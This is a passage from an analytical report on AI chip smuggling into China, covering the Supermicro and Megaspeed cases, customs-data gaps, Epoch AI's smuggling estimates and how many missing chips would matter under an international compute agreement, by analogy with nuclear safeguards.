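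Supermicro's Taiwan subsidiary requires an in-person audit before it sells eight or more servers to a customer. According to the indictment, staff from Nvidia and Supermicro visited the data centre where Flying Tiger claimed it would install the machines, and the insiders in the group hid from their colleagues that the firm had not leased enough space. Even an honest audit at that stage would have shown only that the buyer had room for the servers, not where they would be six months later. In nuclear safeguards terms, the sellers had no continuity of knowledge after delivery.

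American prosecutors brought another case in October 2026, against the owner of a computer supplier. They allege that he used false end-user documents to buy more than $300 million worth of servers and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Outlook India's report on the case stresses that these too are only allegations.

### What customs records show

Shipping and procurement records show some of the trade without relying on prosecutions. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data for restricted Nvidia chips. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 of the chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million, as part of much larger contracts with small intermediary companies. It also identified 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, that went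 through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

Together these come to about $15 million, or 0.6% of the sum in the Supermicro indictment. C4ADS considers its findings almost certainly an undercount, because it counted only chips that the documents named. Its work is better evidence of how chips travel than of how many do. C4ADS found that a Hong Kong importer traded $8.7 million worth of chips on a single day in March 2025, shortly before the United States tightened its controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Some of the most valuable shipments had no weight, freight or insurance figures.

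A gap in the trade statistics suggests much larger volumes. A shipment from one country to another should appear twice, as an export and as an import. Juniewicz's September 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

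This is a kind of shipper-receiver difference, but in the opposite direction from the one at Tokai, where the reprocessing plant measured slightly less plutonium than it should have received. China recorded over six times as much in imports as Malaysia recorded in exports. That fits smuggling, since a smuggler has more reason to hide the export from Malaysian officials than the import from Chinese ones. If the $3.2 billion gap consisted entirely of AI servers, it would represent about 100,000 chips at $31,000 each.

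There are several innocent reasons for such a gap:

- Customs services usually record an import under the country that made the goods, but an export under the last destination known when the goods leave. If a Malaysian factory sells servers to a dealer in Singapore, who later sells them on to Shanghai, China records an import from Malaysia and Malaysia records an export to Singapore.
- Goods that only pass through a free trade zone often stay out of a country's export figures altogether.
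- Customs categories are broad. The statistics in Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, which show Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia rising from $402 million in March 2024 to $1.87 billion a year later, do not separate AI servers from laptops. Two countries can also put the same machine in different categories.
- Makers send chips abroad for testing, sometimes more than once, and owners send them for repair.

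Import values also normally include freight and insurance, and goods that leave in December may arrive in January, but these differences are far too small to explain a sixfold gap. The difference between origin and destination is a more serious alternative explanation to smuggling, because it could apply to any volume of trade. An analyst could test it by checking whether the same gap existed before the export controls, and whether Malaysia's exports to Singapore and Hong Kong rose by a similar amount.

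The gap could also understate smuggling. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 AI servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport that the shipper had declared as electric components. Officials suspect the same syndicate of four other attempts. Servers falsely declared both on leaving Malaysia and on entering China would not appear in either country's server statistics.

### Epoch AI's estimate

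Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of all the AI computing power in China and roughly 3% of the world's. It covers only chips that physically entered China, not computing power rented overseas. Epoch AI built two models, one of chips diverted from legitimate supply chains and one of chips resold to buyers in China. The two totals should be about the same because each smuggled chip must be diverted before it is resold.

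The diversion model starts from a database of twelve cases from 2024 and 2025, which Epoch AI assembled from court documents and press investigations. The cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's figure of "almost 300,000" for alleged smuggling comes from this total. The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 H100e. Another 111,000 come from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that seemed to have far fewer chips at its sites than it had bought. These two cases make up nearly nine tenths of the total. The other ten range from six chips, in a case involving a college student, to about 10,000.

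Epoch AI reduces these figures because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China. For Megaspeed, it allows for anything from zero to 50,000 chips. It also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate overall. It then divides the result by the detection rate, which is the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have discovered. It estimates this rate at about 25%, with a range of 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a footnote.

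A hand calculation shows how much depends on that rate. Taking the middle of the allowed range for both large cases leaves about 106,000 H100e for Supermicro and 55,000 for Megaspeed. The smaller cases add about 30,000, which brings the total to about 191,000. Eighty per cent of that is about 153,000.

| Assumed detection rate | Implied total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
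| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's simulation, which draws thousands of random values for each uncertain input, gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying the detection rate alone reproduces nearly all of that range.

Nobody has measured the share of smuggled chips that investigators detect. Epoch AI bases its estimate on detection rates for other offences, about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It argues that the rate should be higher than for drug smuggling, since catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. This approach is reasonable, but it makes new cases hard to interpret. At a fixed rate of 25%, every 1,000 chips that investigators confirm add 4,000 to the estimated total. But a big new case could equally mean that investigators are now detecting a larger share of the trade, in which case the total might hardly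 change. Without the Supermicro indictment, the hand calculation would give about 270,000 H100e instead of 610,000.

There may already be another such case. The technology news site The Information has alleged that a network linked to Megaspeed moved about 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. That would be more chips than in Epoch AI's whole database. Reuters could not verify the report, and Epoch AI may have already counted some of the chips.

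The resale model estimates smuggling from dealers' sales in China. Reporters for *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times* found between 70 and 100 dealers offering banned chips in 2024. Some sold a few dozen chips a month, and others described orders of hundreds or thousands. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. The geometric means, used because the ranges are so lopsided, are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, or some 120,000 chips in total. Epoch AI then assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips go through dealers or brokers whom reporters could find, which raises the estimate to nearly 145,000.

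For 2025, the resale model raises the top of its range for the months when the United States also banned the H20. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought in chips worth over $1 billion in that period, about $400 million of it through one dealer. Over both years, the model gives a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combines the models by averaging their random draws, giving more weight to the diversion model, which rests on cases with specific quantities. The combined median, 660,000, is still closer to the resale figure because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and averaging pulls the median up towards them. Averaging also narrows the range, which is justified only to the extent that the two models' errors are unrelated. The errors are partly related, since five cases are in both sets of evidence and Epoch AI cannot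 tell how many of the chips in the *Financial Times* report were Supermicro servers that the diversion model had already counted.

### Why three estimates are not three pieces of evidence

The two main earlier estimates appear to support Epoch AI's independently. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. CNAS modelled one route in which shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries, and another in which smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy in bulk from server makers, and re-export part of what they buy. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. It warns that this figure is probably unreliable because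 dealers may advertise chips they do not yet have, and two dealers may offer the same server.

The trial declaration for China uses ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100e by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk took the 140,000 for 2024 from CNAS and added 312,000 for 2025, using a simulation similar to the one CNAS had run. The Supermicro indictment alone led it to raise its 2025 figure by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000.

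| H100e smuggled | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | None | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Total | None | 452,000 (194,000–1.35 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

CNAS estimated 140,000 chips, which Epoch AI converted to the H100e figure in the table. The converted figure is lower because about a third of the chips in the CNAS model were A100s, which have about a third of an H100's computing power. ChinaTalk treated all 140,000 as H100s or similar, so its 2024 figure is about 37,000 H100e higher than its source supports. Epoch AI's own 2024 total is higher than both, mainly because Epoch AI assumes more chips and fewer A100s among them. For 2025, it assumes that about half the smuggled chips were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes.

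Epoch AI says the CNAS model strongly inspired its resale model, and it took its ranges for the number of dealers and their sales in 2024 from CNAS. All three groups also relied on many of the same newspaper investigations, and ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both used the Supermicro indictment. If the reporters overestimated how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates would be too high. Their agreement mainly shows that analysts using the same evidence and similar methods get similar results.

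The trade gap is a better independent check because it does not rely on journalists or prosecutors, but it covers only one route. Even if the whole gap came from smuggling, its roughly 100,000 chips would be about a fifth of the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates for the two years. ChinaTalk's companion article, which worked from the computing power that Chinese AI models require, is also independent. But its estimate covers all the computing power that Chinese companies use, and cannot be used to separate smuggled chips from rented or legal ones.

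Using Epoch AI's median in the trial declaration would raise China's central total from 1.73 million to about 1.93 million H100e. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range, 290,000, is nearly twice the hypothetical world shortfall of 150,000.

### Why a state might declare too few

Even if China joined a restraint agreement, had no secret programme, and asked every company and university to list its chips, many would still have reasons to leave some out. If the register recorded serial numbers, the makers could trace each chip to its first buyer, as Gigabyte did with the Shanghai rack. The American authorities could then use the list to prosecute the intermediaries and impose sanctions on the present owners. An owner might also fear that the agreement would treat smuggled chips as contraband and let officials seize them. A thousand chips at $31,000 each are worth $31 million, and Epoch AI says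 smuggled ones can cost up to twice the maker's price.

ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service a large cluster of smuggled chips, so the owner may also need the brokers who supplied them for spare parts and replacements. A declaration that exposed those brokers could leave the rest of the cluster without support.

Chinese policy gives owners another reason not to report their chips. Beijing discourages companies from buying American AI chips, to help Huawei and other domestic makers, so a company that listed its chips honestly would be telling its own government that it had gone against official policy. Tom's Hardware cites multiple reports that the authorities often ignore gray-market imports. Officials might not want a complete list either, since it would show how much they had tolerated and might strengthen the case in Washington for tighter controls. The agreement would also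 have to settle whether a state is responsible for private smugglers whom it knew about and did not stop.

Even officials who wanted to give an accurate total might not know it. Sales through 70 or more dealers, often a few dozen chips at a time, leave no central record. The university purchases that C4ADS found were parts of larger contracts, so an official who searched only for chip purchases would probably miss them. Malaysia's government has no obvious reason to hide chips that have left the country, but on 30 November its trade minister was still urging Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers so that the authorities could monitor where the chips went.

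An amnesty would remove some of these motives, but it would have to cover more than the owner. A Chinese company safe from punishment at home could still lose its supplier if the supplier were prosecuted in New York or Keelung, so the United States and the transit countries would need to agree not to use the declarations as evidence. They might refuse, particularly while cases like Supermicro's are before the courts. A state could instead let owners report to inspectors in confidence, giving the serial numbers but not the seller's name. But the makers' sales records would still show the first buyer of each chip, and an inspector who compared the two lists would learn which intermediaries had diverted them.

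## When sales records and site counts disagree: the Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out AI chips in data centres across Southeast Asia. It is a rare case in which outsiders have published both the number of chips a company imported and the number later found at its sites. The two numbers differ by about 50,000. Authorities in the United States, Singapore and Malaysia have looked into the company, but none has announced where those chips are.

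The nearest nuclear equivalent is the shipper-receiver difference. When a plant receives a batch of nuclear material, its staff enter the shipper's figure in the books, measure the batch themselves and record any difference on a separate line. This keeps losses in transit separate from the plant's own MUF. At the Tokai reprocessing plant, where the shipping figures were only estimates, the difference was almost 3%. A reactor operator uses the shipper's figures for new fuel and checks that every assembly has arrived, so the difference should be zero. It should be zero for chips too, but Megaspeed's was about 37%.

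### The two counts

Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. The total came from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by the firm Big Trade Data, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). Nvidia staff who visited Megaspeed's sites catalogued servers and racks "equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs", according to Bloomberg's report, as quoted by Epoch AI. At the average import price of about $34,000, the other 50,000 GPUs would have cost around $1.7 billion.

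Nuclear plant staff measure a batch when it arrives, but Nvidia's staff were counting chips that had mostly arrived months earlier. The 50,000 would therefore include any chips that had left Megaspeed's hands in the meantime, which a nuclear account would treat as MUF. The import figure came from a data firm's compilation of customs forms, not from the sellers' invoices. The site count came from Nvidia, which had a commercial interest in finding the chips but no legal power to search for them.

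The published numbers are also hard to reconcile. Thairath, a Thai newspaper, reports that more than half of the imported chips were Blackwells, which means more than 68,000 Blackwells and fewer than 68,000 older chips. But Cryptopolitan reports that Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres. Even with all the older chips, that is fewer than the 86,000 in Nvidia's catalogue. The catalogue may have included chips in warehouses, which Nvidia's staff also inspected, or chips that Megaspeed had bought without importing them itself. Or the customs data may have the wrong mix of models.

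An Nvidia official told Bloomberg that the hardware in the warehouses had not gone to China, but would not say whether it was enough to explain the gap. In mid-November 2025 Nvidia said that the GPUs its partners had shipped to Megaspeed "are where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again. If "substantially" meant 95%, about 6,800 chips would still have been unaccounted for.

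### What investigators have done

The US Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024, after noticing signs that somebody might be diverting chips. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That same month Commerce officers and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check, a visit to see whether goods are being used where and as the buyer declared, and interviewed Megaspeed's then chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the lead in a criminal investigation. This sequence comes from a joint statement by the two departments on 16 November 2026, as Mint reports it. The departments promised to use "the full extent of the law" against any crime by Megaspeed, but announced no charges.

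If those dates are right, Nvidia gave its assurance about the chips five months after it stopped selling to the company. According to the customs data, a new batch of Blackwells reached Megaspeed in November 2025, possibly supplied by server makers or distributors from chips they already held. Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through such firms, which is why Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* describes the controls as hard to enforce after the first sale.

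Singapore's police investigated whether Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations in server purchases, but found too little evidence to establish any. They gave her a warning for knowingly supplying inaccurate information that understated her role in Megaspeed. On 24 November 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said there had been "no basis for further prosecution" of her, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*. The inquiry into the company and six other people continues. The police were checking what a buyer had declared, but a buyer can declare a purchase truthfully and still send the servers elsewhere a year later.

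Malaysia, where Megaspeed does most of its business, has been less clear. The home minister said in November 2026 that police had been investigating since April 2025 whether smugglers used the country as a transit hub. The trade minister had said on 10 November that his ministry had not opened a specific investigation into Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, because it lacked evidence of a breach. Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* reports that the trade ministry then said it had not cleared either company. The ministry is checking whether Speedmatrix re-exported any of the hardware. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that any had left.

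Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that inspections by American and Malaysian officials and by Nvidia found none. On 12 November 2026 it announced that it had hired a US law firm to inventory all its GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that the company did not disclose how many GPUs it owns, which models they are, or what the American officials had examined.

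On 23 November, without waiting for the inventory, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send them American technology and should expect a refusal. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that the department cited a "significant risk" that the companies would divert chips. The department could judge that risk without knowing where any particular chip was.

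### Where the 50,000 chips could be

An inspector with legal access could test each explanation against specific records.

| Explanation | Record that would confirm or exclude it |
|---|---|
| Still in boxes, or not yet delivered | Warehouse receipts, and serial numbers read from opened boxes |
| At sites that Nvidia did not visit | Megaspeed's leases and electricity bills, compared with a list of the visits |
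| Counts taken on different dates | The date of each import and of each site visit |
| Customs records that count differently | Original customs declarations, compared with the suppliers' invoices |
| Resold, or in someone else's ownership | Sales contracts, payments and the new owner's own count |
| Moved to China | Export records, and serial numbers of chips found in China, compared with the suppliers' lists |

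Storage is a plausible explanation for the discrepancy. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the Biden administration's permit system for chip exports to the region was due to start. A buyer hurrying to beat a deadline will get its chips before it has somewhere to install them. Fifty thousand Blackwells need at least 50 megawatts, before counting cooling and the rest of the servers, and few operators could find that much spare power in six weeks. But most of the Blackwells had been in the region for more than six months by December, which weakens this explanation. A warehouse holding $1.7 billion worth of chips should also be easy to show to an inspector, and Nvidia would not say that it had seen one.

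Timing can explain part of the gap. Bloomberg's import total runs to November 2025, and Nvidia was already describing the results of its visits in the middle of that month, so any chips from the November batch that arrived after the visits would count as imported but not found. Timing can't explain the Blackwells that arrived in the spring.

Outside analysts using customs data can reach very different totals. In October 2025 *The New York Times*, using a different trade database, ImportGenius, put Megaspeed's purchases of advanced Nvidia products at nearly $2 billion (reprinted by World Trade Scanner as *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*). Bloomberg's figure two months later was more than twice as high. The two figures may cover different periods, countries or suppliers. Combining import records from two countries can also inflate a total, because a server that entered Malaysia and then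 moved to a data centre in Indonesia might be counted twice.

The imports may also have been counted in the wrong unit, since Nvidia has sometimes counted the two pieces of silicon in a Blackwell separately. If 100,000 of the 136,000 imported GPUs were pieces of Blackwell silicon, Megaspeed would have imported 50,000 Blackwells and 36,000 older chips. The total would be exactly 86,000, which would close the gap. But the price is evidence against this explanation, because $4.6 billion spread over 86,000 chips is about $53,000 each, far above the roughly $31,000 per chip that the servers in the Supermicro case cost. The suppliers' invoices would settle the question.

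Nvidia may also have missed some sites, or servers that belonged to other owners. The list of data centres it gave to Washington differed from both Megaspeed's public account of its facilities and what Megaspeed had told people privately. Nvidia's catalogue covered "Megaspeed-owned" equipment, so it would have left out servers that Megaspeed had imported and then sold to a customer, even if they were still running in the same building.

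The company's own paperwork might show whether that happened. Reuters reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 that add up to about $13.3 billion, nearly three times the value of the recorded imports. But this total can't serve as a count of chips because it includes deposits, loans and linked transactions, and about $300 million of it is agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). A Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba appears in the records, but they do not identify who finally used the computing power. Mint's *Inside Megaspeed's $13.3 billion AI deals* reports that they contain no evidence that the hardware was delivered to China.

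Renting chips to a Chinese customer would not create a shortfall, because the chips stay where they are. American investigators have also asked whether Megaspeed, though registered in Singapore, is Chinese in practice. If it is, the sales could have breached the export rules even if all 136,000 chips were in Malaysia and Indonesia. Nvidia said in 2025 that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. In September 2026, C4ADS described Megaspeed's ownership as a web of people who may have ties to China.

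### The chips in Shanghai

The strongest evidence for diversion comes from a data centre in Shanghai called the Yangtze River Delta Project. In 2024 Megaspeed showed investors a picture of the project to illustrate its largest data centre, which it said was in a "specific area" without naming the country. The rack of 72 Blackwells that Gigabyte traced to a Malaysian customer is at this site. Bloomberg found the rack through a bank's filing that included its serial number, which reporters looked up in a public warranty database. A Chinese company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had offered the rack to the bank as collateral for a loan. The company says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers.

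A second company at the site, Shanghai Kezhan, told a lender that it had 32 servers with H200 chips there. At the usual eight chips per server, those servers and the rack hold 328 chips, less than 1% of the 50,000. The loan documents cover only equipment used as collateral, so the site may hold many more. *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, in The Straits Times, reports that Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent hardware there.

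Some of the servers in Shanghai may have nothing to do with Megaspeed's imports. A person with knowledge of the matter told Bloomberg that suppliers had first sold some of them to Aperia Cloud Services, another Singapore company (Mohan 2026, *Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips*). An inspector who subtracted every restricted chip at the site from Megaspeed's shortfall could therefore be counting chips that Megaspeed never imported. To avoid this error, the inspector would have to trace each chip's sales from its serial number, but the filings for the H200 servers did not include serial numbers.

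Export records might show where the chips went, but only if shippers described their goods honestly. In May 2025 Shanghai Kezhan received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia, declared to customs as "storage chassis". The product code was for computing servers, and the price of $264,108 per unit was too high for a storage chassis but normal for a server with Hopper chips. At that price, the shipment contained about 42 units. Malaysia did not require permits for exporting advanced American chips until July 2025, so its permit files would not cover anything exported that spring, when Megaspeed was doing most of its buying.

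### What the count can and cannot settle

Epoch AI's smuggling model assumes that between zero and 50,000 Megaspeed chips were diverted to China. It sets a minimum above zero for the Supermicro case, because an indictment is stronger evidence than a news investigation.

A better count would hardly narrow Epoch AI's range for Megaspeed. Even if Nvidia rechecked every site and warehouse and established that exactly 50,000 chips were missing, anywhere from zero to 50,000 could have reached China, because the missing chips could be in an unlisted building, with a lawful buyer or in Shanghai. Only evidence of where particular chips went could narrow the range. The 50,000 figure is also not a firm upper limit, since Bloomberg's import figure is a minimum and chips that Nvidia catalogued in 2025 could have left since. The Information alleges that a network with links to Megaspeed moved 240,000 chips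 to China, far more than the company's recorded imports.

The law firm's inventory could establish how many chips Megaspeed holds in late 2026, and a total close to 136,000 would make large-scale diversion look much less likely. But nobody has announced that they sealed the racks or warehouses in 2025, so there is no continuity of knowledge between Nvidia's visits and the new count. Chips could have left and come back, or Megaspeed could have bought replacements. An inspector could confirm that these were the chips in the original shipments only by checking serial numbers, and the lawyers would have to get a list of those from the suppliers, not from their client.

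## How many missing chips would matter

The 50,000 chips that Nvidia's staff did not find at Megaspeed's sites were about a quarter of one per cent of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. That is a small share, but an inspector would want to know what somebody could do with 50,000 chips. Nuclear inspectors compare a shortfall with the significant quantity, which for plutonium is 8 kg, roughly enough for one bomb. No agency has set a similar figure for chips. A rough one is easy to calculate, but it depends heavily on what an agreement prohibits and how long the chips are missing.

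### Chips per training run

Suppose that H100s achieve half their rated speed in a real training run, or about 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. The number of chips needed to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days is then

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ operations a second × 86,400 seconds a day × 90 days) ≈ 13,000

If the chips ran at only 40% of their rated speed, the threshold would be about 16,000 H100s. The main estimate is equivalent to 5,200 Blackwells, or 72 racks, with each Blackwell worth about 2.5 H100s.

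Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model to use more than 10²⁶ operations. Grok 4's run of 5 × 10²⁶, still the largest in Epoch AI's records, would take about 64,000 chips for 90 days.

Estimates for 2026 models are higher but informal. On the online forum LessWrong, *My picture of the present in AI* suggests about 10²⁷ operations for Anthropic's Mythos, and *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* suggests 1.3 × 10²⁷, probably for Mythos 5. The first estimate is based on a guess that a company could give one run 300 megawatts, enough for 200,000 H100s, for three months at 40% of their rated speed. That is plausible, but it only estimates what a company could have done.

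The table repeats the sum for other sizes of run and other lengths of time, again at half the rated speed.

| Operations in the run | Chips to finish in 30 days | In 90 days | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 390 | 130 | 32 |
| 10²⁵ | 3,900 | 1,300 | 320 |
| 10²⁶ | 39,000 | 13,000 | 3,200 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 190,000 | 64,000 | 16,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 390,000 | 130,000 | 32,000 |

A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 1.2 million chip-days, so a state can use many chips for a short time or fewer for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and considers runs of more than a year unlikely under current conditions. A secret programme might be willing to train for longer. A company that trains for two years risks releasing a model that its rivals have already beaten, but under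 a restraint agreement the rivals would not be advancing.

Unlike plutonium in a bomb, chips can be reused, so the same 13,000 chips could complete four training runs of 10²⁶ operations in a year.

### What a one per cent tolerance allows

Google's computing capacity of around 5 million H100e is roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The world total is therefore about 20 million H100e, more than the 15 million in Epoch AI's first release of its sales data. A 1% error in counting 20 million H100e would be 200,000 H100e.

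| Gap in the count | H100e | Runs of 10²⁶ every 90 days | Runs of 5 × 10²⁶ every 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of 15 million | 150,000 | 12 | 2 |
| 1% of 20 million | 200,000 | 15 | 3 |
| Smuggled into China by end of 2025, low estimate | 290,000 | 22 | 5 |
| Same, median | 660,000 | 50 | 10 |
| Same, high estimate | 1.6 million | 120 | 25 |

If inspectors accepted a 1% discrepancy in the world's stock of chips, enough chips could be missing for 15 runs of 10²⁶, a scale no developer had reached before 2025. To notice the loss of chips for one such run, they would have to account for the stock to within 0.065%. Inspectors at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant face the same difficulty, since 1% of its yearly throughput is ten significant quantities of plutonium.

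A fixed percentage tolerance also allows more computing power to go missing as the stock grows. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025. A 1% tolerance would have covered about five runs of 10²⁶ operations at the start of that year and 15 at the end.

A 1% allowance is also most generous to the states with the most chips. If the United States has 72% of the world's computing power, its share of sales since 2022, then 1% of its stock is about 144,000 H100e, enough for 11 runs. For China, with 1.73 million H100e on the central estimate in the trial declaration, 1% is about 17,000, enough for a little more than one run. A country with 200,000 would be allowed to lose track of 2,000, which would take well over a year to do the work of one run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had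 about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, so 1% of a single company's stock could also be enough for a run.

A tolerance would therefore have to be a number of chips. Inspectors could meet a tolerance of 13,000 chips by random sampling, at least for declared chips. If the world's stock were 20 million H100s in servers of eight, and 13,000 chips were removed as whole servers, inspectors would need to check about 4,600 of the 2.5 million servers for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the tolerance were 130 chips, they would need to check about 430,000 servers, more than a sixth of the total.

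Clerical mistakes are harder to deal with at this level of precision. If one register entry in a thousand is wrong for innocent reasons, a stock of 20 million chips will have 20,000 wrong entries, more than the 13,000 missing chips that inspectors are looking for. They would have to clear those errors one serial number at a time, because any statistical allowance for mistakes could hide the missing chips.

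Outsiders' records are much further from that standard. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. It would be a very generous bound, since most of those chips probably belong to small companies that nobody has asked.

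### A quantity that depends on the rules

The IAEA's figure for how much missing plutonium would matter comes mostly from physics, and a bomb will need about as much plutonium in 2040 as it does now. How many missing chips would matter depends first on what states agree to ban.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for AI agreements, four of which set a numerical threshold for prohibited training. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁵, and Miotti and colleagues and, separately, Aguirre would ban runs above 10²⁷. Reaching those thresholds in 90 days would take 130, 1,300 and 130,000 chips. If 13,000 chips were missing, they could reach the strictest threshold a hundred times in 90 days, but would need more than two years to reach the loosest once.

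Some proposals also limit how fast a group of chips can calculate. Miotti and colleagues would prohibit more than 10¹⁹ operations a second, which is 5,000 H100s at full rated speed if the limit refers to 8-bit operations. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take over three years at that speed, so the speed limit is much stricter than a 10²⁷ limit on total operations, and 5,000 missing chips would be the number to worry about. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher.

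An agreement might also ban things other than training. A state that stole a finished model would need only enough chips to run it. If the agreement limited how many AI agents a state could run, 8-bit speed would be a poor measure of the danger from missing chips, and inspectors might have to value them differently.

A final training run may also understate what a whole programme needs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, who considers experiments essential before a long and expensive run. If the final run used a quarter of a programme's computing, a secret programme would need 13,000 chips for a year to produce one model trained with 10²⁶ operations, and inspectors would have longer to find them. But a state that copied a known recipe could skip many of the experiments. Epoch AI tried to test this on two Chinese developers,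 MiniMax and Z.ai, expecting followers to spend a larger share of their research computing on final runs. MiniMax did and Z.ai did not, and Epoch AI calls the evidence inconclusive because it has data on only three companies. A state could also run the experiments on its declared chips, if inspectors could not tell them from permitted work.

### What better algorithms do to the figure

Even if the rules stayed the same, the number of chips that could produce a dangerous model would fall as algorithms and data improved. Scher and colleagues give this as one reason for setting their limits low; another is that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. They point out that gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, took only about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That would take 640 chips 90 days, a twentieth of the number of chips needed for 10²⁶ operations in the same time.

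If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, which may be a cautious assumption, 6,500 chips could do next year what takes 13,000 now, and about 1,600 could do it after three years. If the requirement falls to a third each year, about 480 chips would be enough after three years and 54 after five.

This would soon make a serious violation too small for satellites to find reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find a site of 10,000 H100e or more if nobody is trying to hide it, though they acknowledge this figure rests on a single analysis. A run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days needs a site only slightly larger. If the required size halves every year, it would fall below 10,000 H100e in less than five months.

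Baker suggests that states would ideally keep lowering a computing threshold so that it continues to cover dangerous development. Each reduction would bring more innocent owners under inspection and could make old losses significant. Inspectors might decide in the first year that 7,000 missing chips are too few to matter, then find in the second that the same chips are a significant quantity. Nuclear inspectors do not have this problem when they close the file on 2 kg of plutonium. Chip inspectors would therefore have to keep records of small unexplained losses, and total them, for as long as the chips were likely to work.

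Growth in frontier training, by contrast, is a reason to raise the figure. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and expects around 30 models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A government worried mainly about falling behind a rival might conclude that 13,000 missing chips matter less each year. That is fair in a race, but it assumes that everyone keeps building. An agreement that stopped the growth at declared sites would remove this reason for raising the figure. Better algorithms would still be a reason to lower it, unless the agreement's restrictions on research slowed their progress as well.

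### Whether scattered chips count

Thirteen thousand chips could not train a frontier model if each were in a different place, because chips in a training run constantly exchange results and need fast connections. A site for 13,000 H100s would also need cooling, engineers and at least 13 megawatts of power. Many of the chips that reach China go in small lots to companies and universities, which use them for ordinary work. A smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100e therefore does not mean that 50 illegal runs are under way.

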